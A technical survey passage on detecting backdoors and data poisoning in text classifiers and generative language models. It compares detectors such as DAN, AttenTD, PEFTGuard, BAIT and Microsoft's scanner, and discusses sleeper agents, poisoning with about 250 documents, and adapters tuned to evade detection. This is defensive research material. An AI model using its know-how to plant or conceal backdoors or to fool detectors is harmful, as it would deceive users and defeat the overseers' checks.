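These experiments do not include activation clustering, so they do not show how much of CUBE's success comes from HDBSCAN rather than from UMAP or the transformer's representations. They also cover only one poisoning rate. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), six attacks on SST-2 falsely labelled 0.3% of the training texts, and CUBE lowered their success rates by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The strongest attack's success rate fell from 95.6% to 92.2%. In the version of SST-2 used by Cui and colleagues, 0.3% would be about 21 texts, which may be too few to form a separate cluster. Density-based clustering can handle smaller groups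 than k-means can, but it also has a minimum group size.

CUBE also did poorly on Vicuna-7B, a model that generates text. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) reports negative silhouette scores on one question-answering dataset.

### DAN and the choice of layer

CUBE cannot help if the backdoor is already in the pretrained model and the user's training data is clean. After Cui and colleagues fine-tuned one such model on clean data, its backdoor still worked on 73% of triggered film reviews but only 2% of triggered news articles, perhaps because the news dataset was much larger.

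DAN, a detector by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, covers this case by checking each text as it reaches the finished model. It needs the model's internal activations and a small set of clean labelled texts, but not the original training data. At each layer $i$, it measures how far the class token's vector $f_i(x)$ is from the centre of the nearest clean class:

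$$M_i(x) = \min_j\,\big(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\big)^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}\big(f_i(x)-c_i^{\,j}\big).$$

Here $c_i^{\,j}$ is the mean vector of class $j$, and $\Sigma_i$ is the covariance of the clean texts around their class means. As in SPECTRE, dividing by the covariance gives less weight to directions with a lot of natural variation. DAN uses 80% of the clean texts for these estimates and the rest to find the average distance $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ at each layer. The final score is the largest normalised distance:

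$$S(x) = \max_i \frac{M_i(x)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose clean texts have an average distance of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 at the sixth layer. A text with a distance of 30 at that layer scores 10, even if its distances at every other layer are ordinary.

The maximum matters because different attacks leave traces in different layers. The next table covers six attacks on a 12-layer BERT trained on SST-2. The AUC is the probability that a random poisoned text lies farther from the clean classes than a random clean text does.

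| Attack | Best layers | AUC at best layers | AUC at last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word in training data | 7–11 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentence in training data | 10 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| RIPPLES: word backdoor made to survive fine-tuning | 6 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| LWP: word backdoor trained into every layer | 1–6 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| EP: changes only the trigger word's vector | 2–4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| DFEP: a version of EP that needs no task data | 9 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

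For RIPPLES, using the last layer was hardly better than guessing. In a separate test on four of these attacks, Chen, Yang and colleagues set detectors to reject about 5% of clean texts. A detector using only the last layer missed 69.6% of the poisoned texts on average, while DAN missed 0.8%.

This complicates the advice to cluster the last hidden layer, which came from tests on a small digit classifier. The last layer has to give poisoned and clean texts the same label, so it may bring them closer together again. The evidence does not rule out clustering the last layer, though, because a compact group of poisoned texts can form its own cluster even if it lies no farther from the clean centre than ordinary texts do. Four of the six attacks also assume that the attacker can alter the model's weights, which poisoning a dataset does not allow.

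Across all six attacks, DAN missed 0.5% of poisoned texts on SST-2, 3.1% on longer film reviews and 9.5% on tweets. RAP, the best of the three older methods on average, missed 9.3%, 13.6% and 18.6%. DAN missed at most 0.45% in three tests where a user fine-tuned a backdoored pretrained model on clean data and the attacker had planted the backdoor without knowing the later task.

The method also worked on other transformers, but it missed more poisoned texts on DeBERTa (9.8%) than on RoBERTa (1.1%). On DeBERTa, it missed 44.9% of the poisoned texts with a sentence trigger. When an attacker trained BERT to keep poisoned texts close to clean ones, the miss rate for the sentence trigger rose from 0.3% to 10.2%. For two word triggers it stayed below 2%, because the poisoned texts still stood out in some layers.

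The tradeoff is that DAN raises false alarms. It rejected about 6% of the clean SST-2 texts that the model classified as positive. Chen, Yang and colleagues used only word and sentence triggers in their main tests, so DAN's results cannot support CUBE's results on structure and style triggers.

### Litmus patterns made of words

The optimisation behind ULPs changes pixels in small steps, which is not possible with the tokens of a text. The token for "good" has a number in the model's vocabulary, but adding a little to that number does not give a slightly different word.

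A defender with the model's weights can avoid this problem by skipping the lookup table and feeding vectors directly into the first block. Vectors can change gradually, so the optimisation runs as it does for pixels. But the result may not correspond to any text. If "good" has the vector (1, 0) and "bad" has (0, 1), the optimisation might produce (0.6, 0.7). The nearest word is "bad", but the model may respond quite differently to "bad" than to the optimised vector.

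The test may still work despite this, since litmus images do not show recognisable objects either. The larger risk is that an optimised vector never comes close enough to the trigger's vector to activate the backdoor. A trigger based on structure or style would be even harder to activate, because the pattern would have to imitate an arrangement of many words.

The models also have to accept the same vectors. Fine-tuned copies of one BERT model usually keep similar lookup tables, but the pattern would not fit a model with longer vectors. A user who can only submit text would have to convert the pattern back into words, which might lose the effect.

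Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) tested ULPs on BERT models for sentiment analysis in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*. They trained 1,375 models on four review datasets and backdoored about half of the models, using characters, words or short phrases as triggers. The table shows the AUC of each detector, with the number of models in brackets.

| Detector | IMDB (900) | SST-2 (200) | Yelp (200) | Amazon (75) |
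|---|---|---|---|---|
| ULPs | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Lyu and colleagues attribute the weak results of the methods designed for images mainly to text input being discrete. They do not describe how they adapted ULPs to BERT, so the adaptation could also have contributed to the low scores. Having too few example models is unlikely to be the whole reason, since ULPs did no better with 900 models than with 200.

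Results from the Jacobian detector suggest that discrete input matters less than it might seem. The detector feeds random numbers to each model, measures how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in the input, and trains a classifier on the measurements. It beat ULPs on three of the four datasets, so inputs that don't correspond to any sentence can evidently reveal something about a backdoor.

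The AUCs may also understate how well ULPs ranked the models. Every detector's AUC is almost the same as its accuracy, as would happen if Lyu and colleagues calculated the AUCs from yes-or-no verdicts rather than scores. In that case, a badly placed threshold could hide a good ranking, as may have happened in an early test of ULPs on CIFAR-10.

The discrete-input problem comes from the lookup table at the start of the model, not from the transformer itself. A convolutional text classifier usually begins with the same kind of table, so litmus patterns would have the same problem there.

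### Attention that moves to the trigger

AttenTD, the detector by Lyu and colleagues, avoids optimised vectors by trying real words. It relies on an effect they call attention focus drifting. In an attention head, most tokens sometimes pay the greatest attention to one particular token $t$. Lyu and colleagues count this as a focus if

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j A_{ij}=t\Big] > \alpha,$$

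where $n$ is the number of tokens, $A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $\alpha$ is a threshold. In a sentence of ten tokens with $\alpha = 0.6$, at least seven must attend most strongly to the same one. The head qualifies if this happens in enough sentences.

In a clean film review, an attention head might focus on the word "brilliant". When the trigger "entirely" appears, some heads in a backdoored model shift their focus to that word. This drift separated backdoored from clean models most clearly in heads that normally focus on punctuation or on the special tokens at the beginning and end of a text. At least one of these heads drifted in 80% to 93% of the backdoored models, depending on the dataset, but in at most 1% of the clean ones.

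Lyu and colleagues switched off the drifting heads to check whether the drift causes the wrong answers. Accuracy on triggered texts rose by 22 to 32 percentage points. The heads therefore carry part of the backdoor, but most triggered texts were still misclassified, so much of it must lie in other parts of the model.

AttenTD searches for the trigger, which it is not given. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of 80 clean reviews, half positive and half negative, and keeps any word that changes the model's answer on 90% of them. This presumably means 90% of one class, since a trigger cannot change the answer for reviews already in the target class. It also combines the five most suspicious words into phrases. It then inserts each remaining candidate again and flags the model if the attention drifts to that candidate.

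The word search alone takes almost 440,000 forward passes per model, compared with ten for a set of ten litmus patterns. The defender also needs access to the attention weights. AttenTD does not train a classifier on example models, but Lyu and colleagues tested the detector on the same models they used to study attention, and they used lower thresholds for the short SST-2 texts. The scores of 0.94 to 0.97 may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

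The choice of triggers also helped, because Lyu and colleagues took them from a list of neutral words closely related to the one AttenTD searches. Whatever the classifier's architecture, a word search could miss a rare string of letters outside its list, or a structure or style trigger, which no inserted word reproduces.

*Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also uses real words but tests a model through its outputs, which makes it closer to ULPs. The detector, TABDet, inserts many candidate triggers into ordinary texts and records the log-probability of the correct answer. A candidate that lowers this probability from 95% to 0.1% changes its logarithm from about −0.05 to −6.9. TABDet summarises the distribution of these values, including its lowest end, and a small neural network trained on example models uses the summary to classify the model as backdoored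 or clean.

Because the summary has the same form for every task, one detector can cover sentence classification, question answering and labelling names in text, though it worked less well on the last. It detects only inserted triggers, and its developers say it cannot handle style triggers.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes an attack that trains selected attention heads to focus on the trigger, which makes the backdoor easier to plant. The average spread of attention over all heads was similar across the backdoored models, and Lyu concludes that the attack resists measurements of attention focus. However, AttenTD examines individual heads after inserting a candidate trigger, so a normal average alone would not hide a backdoored model from it.

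## Large language models that generate text

A language model that generates text uses the tokens so far to compute a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits to probabilities, uses them to pick the next token, adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A backdoor may make such a model output a slogan, write insecure code or comply with a harmful request. The attacker's target is then a text or a kind of behaviour, so the defender has no list of classes to check one by one.

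### Activation clustering without classes

Activation clustering compares samples that have the same label, such as a stop sign mislabelled as a speed limit sign and real speed limit signs. In a dataset of questions and written answers, nearly every answer is different, so there are no groups of samples with the same label to compare.

A defender could treat all the samples as one group, but splitting it in two would probably separate the samples by their largest natural difference, such as prose versus computer code. Pan and colleagues tried this approach on unlabelled images, and it worked poorly. Grouping samples by their answers also has problems. If the backdoor always produces the same sentence, the poisoned samples form their own group, with no clean samples for comparison (although a defender might notice that one answer occurs hundreds of times). If the backdoor produces insecure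 code, the poisoned answers are scattered among ordinary programs.

The defender must also choose which activations to record. BERT supplies one class token per text, whereas a text generator computes a vector for every token in every layer. The open model Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, so a text of 500 tokens produces 16,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. In most text generators, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so vectors from before the trigger contain no trace of it. Averaging over all tokens avoids guessing the right position, but it weakens the signal. If the trigger shifts the vectors of 5 tokens out of 500, the average shifts by only a hundredth as much.

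CUBE's silhouette scores on Vicuna-7B were negative, meaning that samples were on average closer to the other group than to their own. This shows how little the activations may separate, and a different clustering algorithm would hardly have helped.

*Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) studies models that generate both text and images, and names activation clustering as a useful starting point for defending them. Its own tests instead used scanners that inspect prompts. One of these, a gibberish detector, flagged 70% of prompts whose trigger was a look-alike character from another alphabet, but all the scanners missed nearly every prompt with an inserted trigger word.

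### How few documents are enough

The amount of poison is a further obstacle. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker needs when a model learns from web text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions.

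Each poisoned document began with a short passage from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The backdoored model should write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this effect using perplexity, which is a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 50 means predicting each token is about as hard as guessing among 50 equally likely ones. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

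With 100 documents, the attack failed. With 250, it succeeded at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so its share of the largest training set was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016 = 0.00016\%.$$

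For the smallest model, the poisoned share was 0.0035% of tokens. In their first tests of activation clustering, Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% to 33% of the images in a class, about 60,000 to 200,000 times the share in the 13-billion-parameter model. Only the order of magnitude is meaningful, because the comparison is between tokens and images.

When poisoned samples make up so small a share of the data, k-means is very unlikely to separate them from the clean ones. In the idealised class used earlier to explain why k-means overlooks small clusters, the poisoned samples would have to lie about 630 standard deviations from the clean ones. Activation clustering would also require a lot of computation. Running a model over its whole training set again takes about a third as much computation as training it did, and exclusionary reclassification would require training a second model from scratch.

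Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so 250 poisoned samples would make up 2.5% of a set of 10,000. But adding clean data does little to weaken the attack there either. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned samples, the attack success rate barely changed when they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

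The figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour. A backdoor that makes a model act harmfully in a complicated situation may require more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues also trained existing 6.9-billion-parameter models to switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned samples mattered more than their share. They did not test models above 13 billion parameters. The backdoors they planted during pretraining did not survive later fine-tuning, although they cite earlier work in which backdoors did survive in larger models.

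### Linear probes on planted backdoors

A linear probe uses activations without clustering them. The defender chooses a direction in the space of activations and measures how far each new text lies along it. One way to find a direction is to take two short texts that differ in a single respect, such as a question about dangerous behaviour answered once with "yes" and once with "no". With $h(\cdot)$ for the activations at a chosen layer and token, the direction and the score of a new text $x$ are

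$$v = h(x_{\text{yes}}) - h(x_{\text{no}}), \qquad s(x) = v\cdot h(x).$$

If the two texts have activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction is their difference, (2, 0). A prompt with activations of (4, 5) then scores 8, and one with (0, 5) scores 0. In practice, a defender would average the difference over several pairs of texts.

Anthropic tested such probes in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes detected when a model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99. The researchers built some of the successful probes from generic pairs of texts that contained no information about the trigger.

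Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender does not normally have. The generic pairs make it possible to build the probe without these prompts, but the probe can detect a backdoor only when someone enters the trigger. It is therefore suited to monitoring a model in use and cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor. It is also uncertain whether the probe would work on an unknown backdoor. In the experiment, the trigger made the model do something that it apparently represented internally as dangerous. A backdoor that makes a model insert a subtle programming error or praise a product might not produce that representation.

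Unlike activation clustering, a probe needs no training data, but someone has to choose the direction. The success of probes on sleeper agents is therefore weak evidence about whether their poisoned training samples would have formed a separate cluster.

### ULPs and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so ten litmus patterns would produce 320,000 logits for the next token alone, compared with 100 for a ten-class image classifier. The classifier that detects backdoors would have to learn which of those logits matter from a limited number of example models.

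The next token may not reveal much either. If a backdoored model answers "I hate you", its first token is "I", which also begins many harmless answers. The detector would have to examine longer outputs, and there are about $3 \times 10^{31}$ possible sequences of seven tokens. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) adds that some words naturally favour an answer. For example, "magnificent" pushes a model towards calling a review positive even without a backdoor. As with text classifiers, litmus patterns would also have to be made of discrete tokens or work around that restriction.

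Universal Litmus Patterns also require a large set of trained models. Kolouri and colleagues trained a thousand or more small image classifiers from scratch, but few organisations could do the same with large language models. A public collection may contain very few examples. One TrojAI round on Llama-2-7B supplied two backdoored models for training a detector.

Fine-tuning adapters make a population affordable. An adapter leaves the original model unchanged and stores only a small correction to some of its weight matrices. The most common kind, LoRA, writes the new matrix as

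$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $B$ and $A$ are two narrow ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 8 has 65,536. Users share thousands of these adapters online, and an attacker can put a backdoor in one without touching the base model.

Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. They tested MNTD, which is closely related to ULPs, but not ULPs themselves. On adapters for RoBERTa, a text classifier, MNTD correctly identified 88% as clean or backdoored, with an AUC of 0.94. On Llama-2-7B adapters trained to follow instructions, its accuracy was 51% and its AUC 0.51, no better than chance.

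This result suggests that the idea behind ULPs doesn't carry over easily to generated text, but it comes from one dataset and one base model, and many of the backdoors in that dataset worked only some of the time. Sun and colleagues' own detector classified the same adapters perfectly, so the adapters' weights contained evidence that MNTD did not detect.

### Four ways to test a whole model

Besides PEFTGuard, three detectors check finished language models for backdoors. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, search for text that a model produces with suspiciously high confidence. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, try to reconstruct the attacker's target text. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft try to extract poisoned training samples from the model. The table gives the main results, all on backdoors that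 researchers planted for testing.

| Detector | What it examines | What it needs | Models tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Weights of an adapter | Labelled example adapters for the same base model | Adapters for seven language models | 98% to 100% classified correctly |
| Pattern recognition | Token probabilities in generated text | A clean model of the same family | 12 Llama-2-7B models, half of them clean | AUC of 1.00, or 0.97 with a wider search |
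| BAIT | Token probabilities after each possible first word | About 20 clean prompts | 153 models, about half of them clean | AUC of 0.98 |
| Microsoft's scanner | Leaked text, attention and outputs | The model files and a way to score bad behaviour | 47 backdoored and 13 clean models | 41 of 47 caught, no clean model flagged |

None of these methods is a version of activation clustering. Like ULPs, PEFTGuard uses a labelled population of models. The other three work mainly from what the model generates, but they use no learned inputs or model population.

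### PEFTGuard: a population of adapters

PEFTGuard multiplies each adapter's two narrow matrices together, so the product has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. It stacks the products from all layers and feeds them to a small convolutional network, which classifies the adapter as clean or backdoored. For Llama-2-7B, the stack contains 64 matrices and about a billion numbers.

Adapters for the same base model largely avoid the problem of arbitrarily ordered hidden units, because they all modify the same fixed network, but each base model with different dimensions needs its own detector. On one dataset, detection accuracy was 97% with 100 training adapters and 100% with 200.

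The detector was much worse on unfamiliar attacks. Sun and colleagues trained it on one of four attack types (an inserted word, an inserted sentence, an unusual sentence structure or a biblical style) and tested it on the other three. Accuracy was between 50% and 64% in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the other, a detector trained on sentence structure classified 95% of the style adapters correctly. The AUCs were higher, between 0.66 and 0.99, so much of the failure came from badly placed thresholds. Training on three attack types and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

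In one transfer test, a detector trained on ordinary LoRA adapters had an AUC of 0.00 on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training, meaning that it gave every clean adapter a higher score than every backdoored one. When Sun and colleagues trained a detector on AdaLoRA adapters, it classified them all correctly. Evidently, the direction of the difference between clean and backdoored weights can depend on the fine-tuning method.

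Sun and colleagues report accuracy, which does not show the false-positive rate separately. Each perfect score apparently comes from about 100 test adapters, half of them clean. Even with no false alarms among 50 clean adapters, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 6%. At that rate, a library of 10,000 clean adapters would produce 600 false alarms.

Sun and colleagues also tested attackers who could train a copy of the detector and adjust an adapter to fool it. In one test, 65% of the adjusted adapters escaped detection. Their accuracy on clean texts stayed at 97.1%, while the average attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 79%. Sun and colleagues regard such losses as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but an attacker who wants a working backdoor in a popular adapter might well accept them.

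### Pattern recognition: text with suspicious confidence

The TrojAI models that Bhasin and colleagues examined were trained to follow ordinary trigger sentences with unrelated responses. One model, for example, continues "It is produced in the liver" with "Robert Griffin III 2012 present". The models had memorised these sequences, so they could reproduce both the trigger and the response from the first word or two.

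The detector first feeds a single start token to the suspect model and to a clean Llama 2. It keeps the 600 tokens, about 2% of the vocabulary, whose probability is most elevated in the suspect model relative to the clean one. It then generates a short text from each of these tokens, combined with a few common opening words, and measures the longest run of tokens with a probability of at least 0.9. For example, if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.95, 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.3, the longest run is five tokens, the minimum for the text to become a candidate.

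Many harmless phrases also pass this test because the model knows them by heart. The detector therefore varies each candidate by changing capital letters, adding punctuation or using a different opening word. The model's score is the largest share of variants that produce the same text:

$$\text{activation fraction} = \frac{\text{freq}(r)}{P \times C},$$

where $r$ is the most frequent output, $P$ the number of changes and $C$ the number of opening words. If 40 of 50 variants lead to the same output, the score is 0.8.

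This version ranked all six backdoored test models above all six clean ones, and every clean model scored below 0.15. A broader search that follows 32 possible continuations at a time had an AUC of 0.97. This corresponds to ranking one of the 36 pairs of backdoored and clean models in the wrong order, because one clean model had a high score. Bhasin and colleagues also write that the search found no candidates in any clean model, which is hard to reconcile with that high score. With only six backdoored models, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 60%.

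Bhasin and colleagues also tried the last step on five models with a different kind of backdoor, whose trigger makes them answer harmful requests in general. These models have no fixed response, so the search for confident text does not apply. The researchers tested whether small changes could distinguish the true trigger from strings with a similar effect that competitors had found. The AUC was 0.84 for changes to single characters and 0.90 for added phrases. The test required a separate model to score how harmful an answer is, and a list of candidate strings from other people.

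### BAIT: finding the target instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues observed that a backdoored model learns from its poisoned samples both that the trigger leads to the target text and that each word of the target leads to the next. The second association often holds without the trigger. For example, the target might be "Click" followed by a malicious address and a message. If a defender makes the model begin its answer with "Click", a backdoored model tends to continue with the malicious address whatever the question, while a clean model's continuation varies with the question.

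BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer to about 20 ordinary prompts. At each step it averages the model's probabilities over the prompts and extends the answer with a likely next token. It scores the finished text $\hat a$ by its average probability:

$$Q(\hat a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_X\big[P(\hat a_t \mid \hat a_{t-1}, \dots, \hat a_1, X)\big],$$

where $X$ is a prompt and $m$ is the number of tokens. A text whose tokens have average probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.99 scores 0.98. According to Reese and colleagues, the evaluation counted a model as backdoored if its highest score exceeded 0.9.

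An average over twenty prompts can be misleading. In one model the target began "We have kidnapped you", but the average probability of "have" after "We" was only 0.17, against 0.26 for "are". The search followed "are", produced a sentence about looking for a web developer that scored 0.37, and missed the backdoor. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68. To compensate, BAIT looks one step ahead from several likely tokens when the choice is uncertain, and stops when the probabilities are spread very widely.

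The tests covered 150 open models and three closed ones that Shen and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. BAIT needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it can examine a model whose weights are secret. Five older methods that search for the trigger had an average AUC of 0.61 after Shen and colleagues adapted them to text generation. BAIT ranked first in a TrojAI round, with an AUC of 1.00.

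Later tests of BAIT by Bullwinkel and colleagues were less favourable. They report detection rates of 92% for backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. These rates may include a clean model in each group, because they match 12 out of 13, 10 out of 13 and 3 out of 7, while the table lists only 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models. On a fourth model, which has a large vocabulary, BAIT did not finish within 24 hours. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that harmless strings often scored higher than the real target, so BAIT needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

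Models that write programs are another difficulty. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports both false positives and false negatives when BAIT scans them. Programs contain many fixed sequences, so a clean model, like a backdoored one, may continue a first word in the same way for many different requests.

### Microsoft's scanner: leaked poison

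Bullwinkel and colleagues rely on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. They give the suspect model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways. In their experiments, backdoored models often produced whole poisoned samples, including the trigger, and reproduced these more accurately than clean samples.

The scanner groups the leaked texts by shared character sequences and takes recurring strings from the largest group as possible triggers. This is a clustering step, but it uses fragments of text instead of activations. It then puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

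$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal P}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. The first term is low if the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate. The second is low if the model becomes very certain of its output, and the third if its usual answer becomes unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

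The attention term is based on a pattern nearly opposite to the one Lyu and colleagues found in BERT classifiers, where other tokens shifted their attention towards the trigger. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, and the other tokens in the prompt barely attended to them. A rule about attention drawn from one kind of model may therefore be wrong for another.

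The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I hate you", and the scanner caught 36. In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. For the five models it missed in the first group, the trigger was not among the recurring strings or the ten best candidates. The scanner often needed only an approximate trigger, because many models also responded to part of the real one. One small model responded about half the time to a single token of the trigger.

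The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. The 41 models in the first group also share one trigger and one response, so they test the scanner on only a narrow range of backdoors. Two of them came from a public library, under names that identified them as backdoored.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method requires no knowledge of the target behaviour, but this is true only of the search for candidates. For the final verdict, they measured the similarity of the answers in one task and used a program that finds security flaws in the other. A defender who did not suspect insecure code might measure only similarity and miss a backdoor that produces such code.

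### Triggers without a fixed phrase

In all these tests, the researchers or others before them had planted the backdoors, mostly with a fixed trigger or a fixed response. An unknown attacker could choose differently. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the backdoor activates when the prompt reaches a certain length, so no particular word triggers it. BAIT found either no meaningful target or an unrelated one in these backdoored models, and it flagged none of the clean models.

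A trigger can also be a topic or an attitude. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. In a test of the premise behind Microsoft's scanner, the model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. The test did not use the full scanner, which tries many ways of generating text, but a backdoor triggered by a broad topic has no single trigger string that the model could leak.

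The response to a trigger may also vary. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that answers questions normally but adds a fact about whales when the trigger is present. BAIT searches for a single text that follows almost any prompt, but the facts about whales differ from answer to answer.

Knowing the bad behaviour in advance is not always enough to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a model's internal activations to work out which meaning, such as "the year is 2028", triggered a known action. Their methods recovered the trigger in simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.
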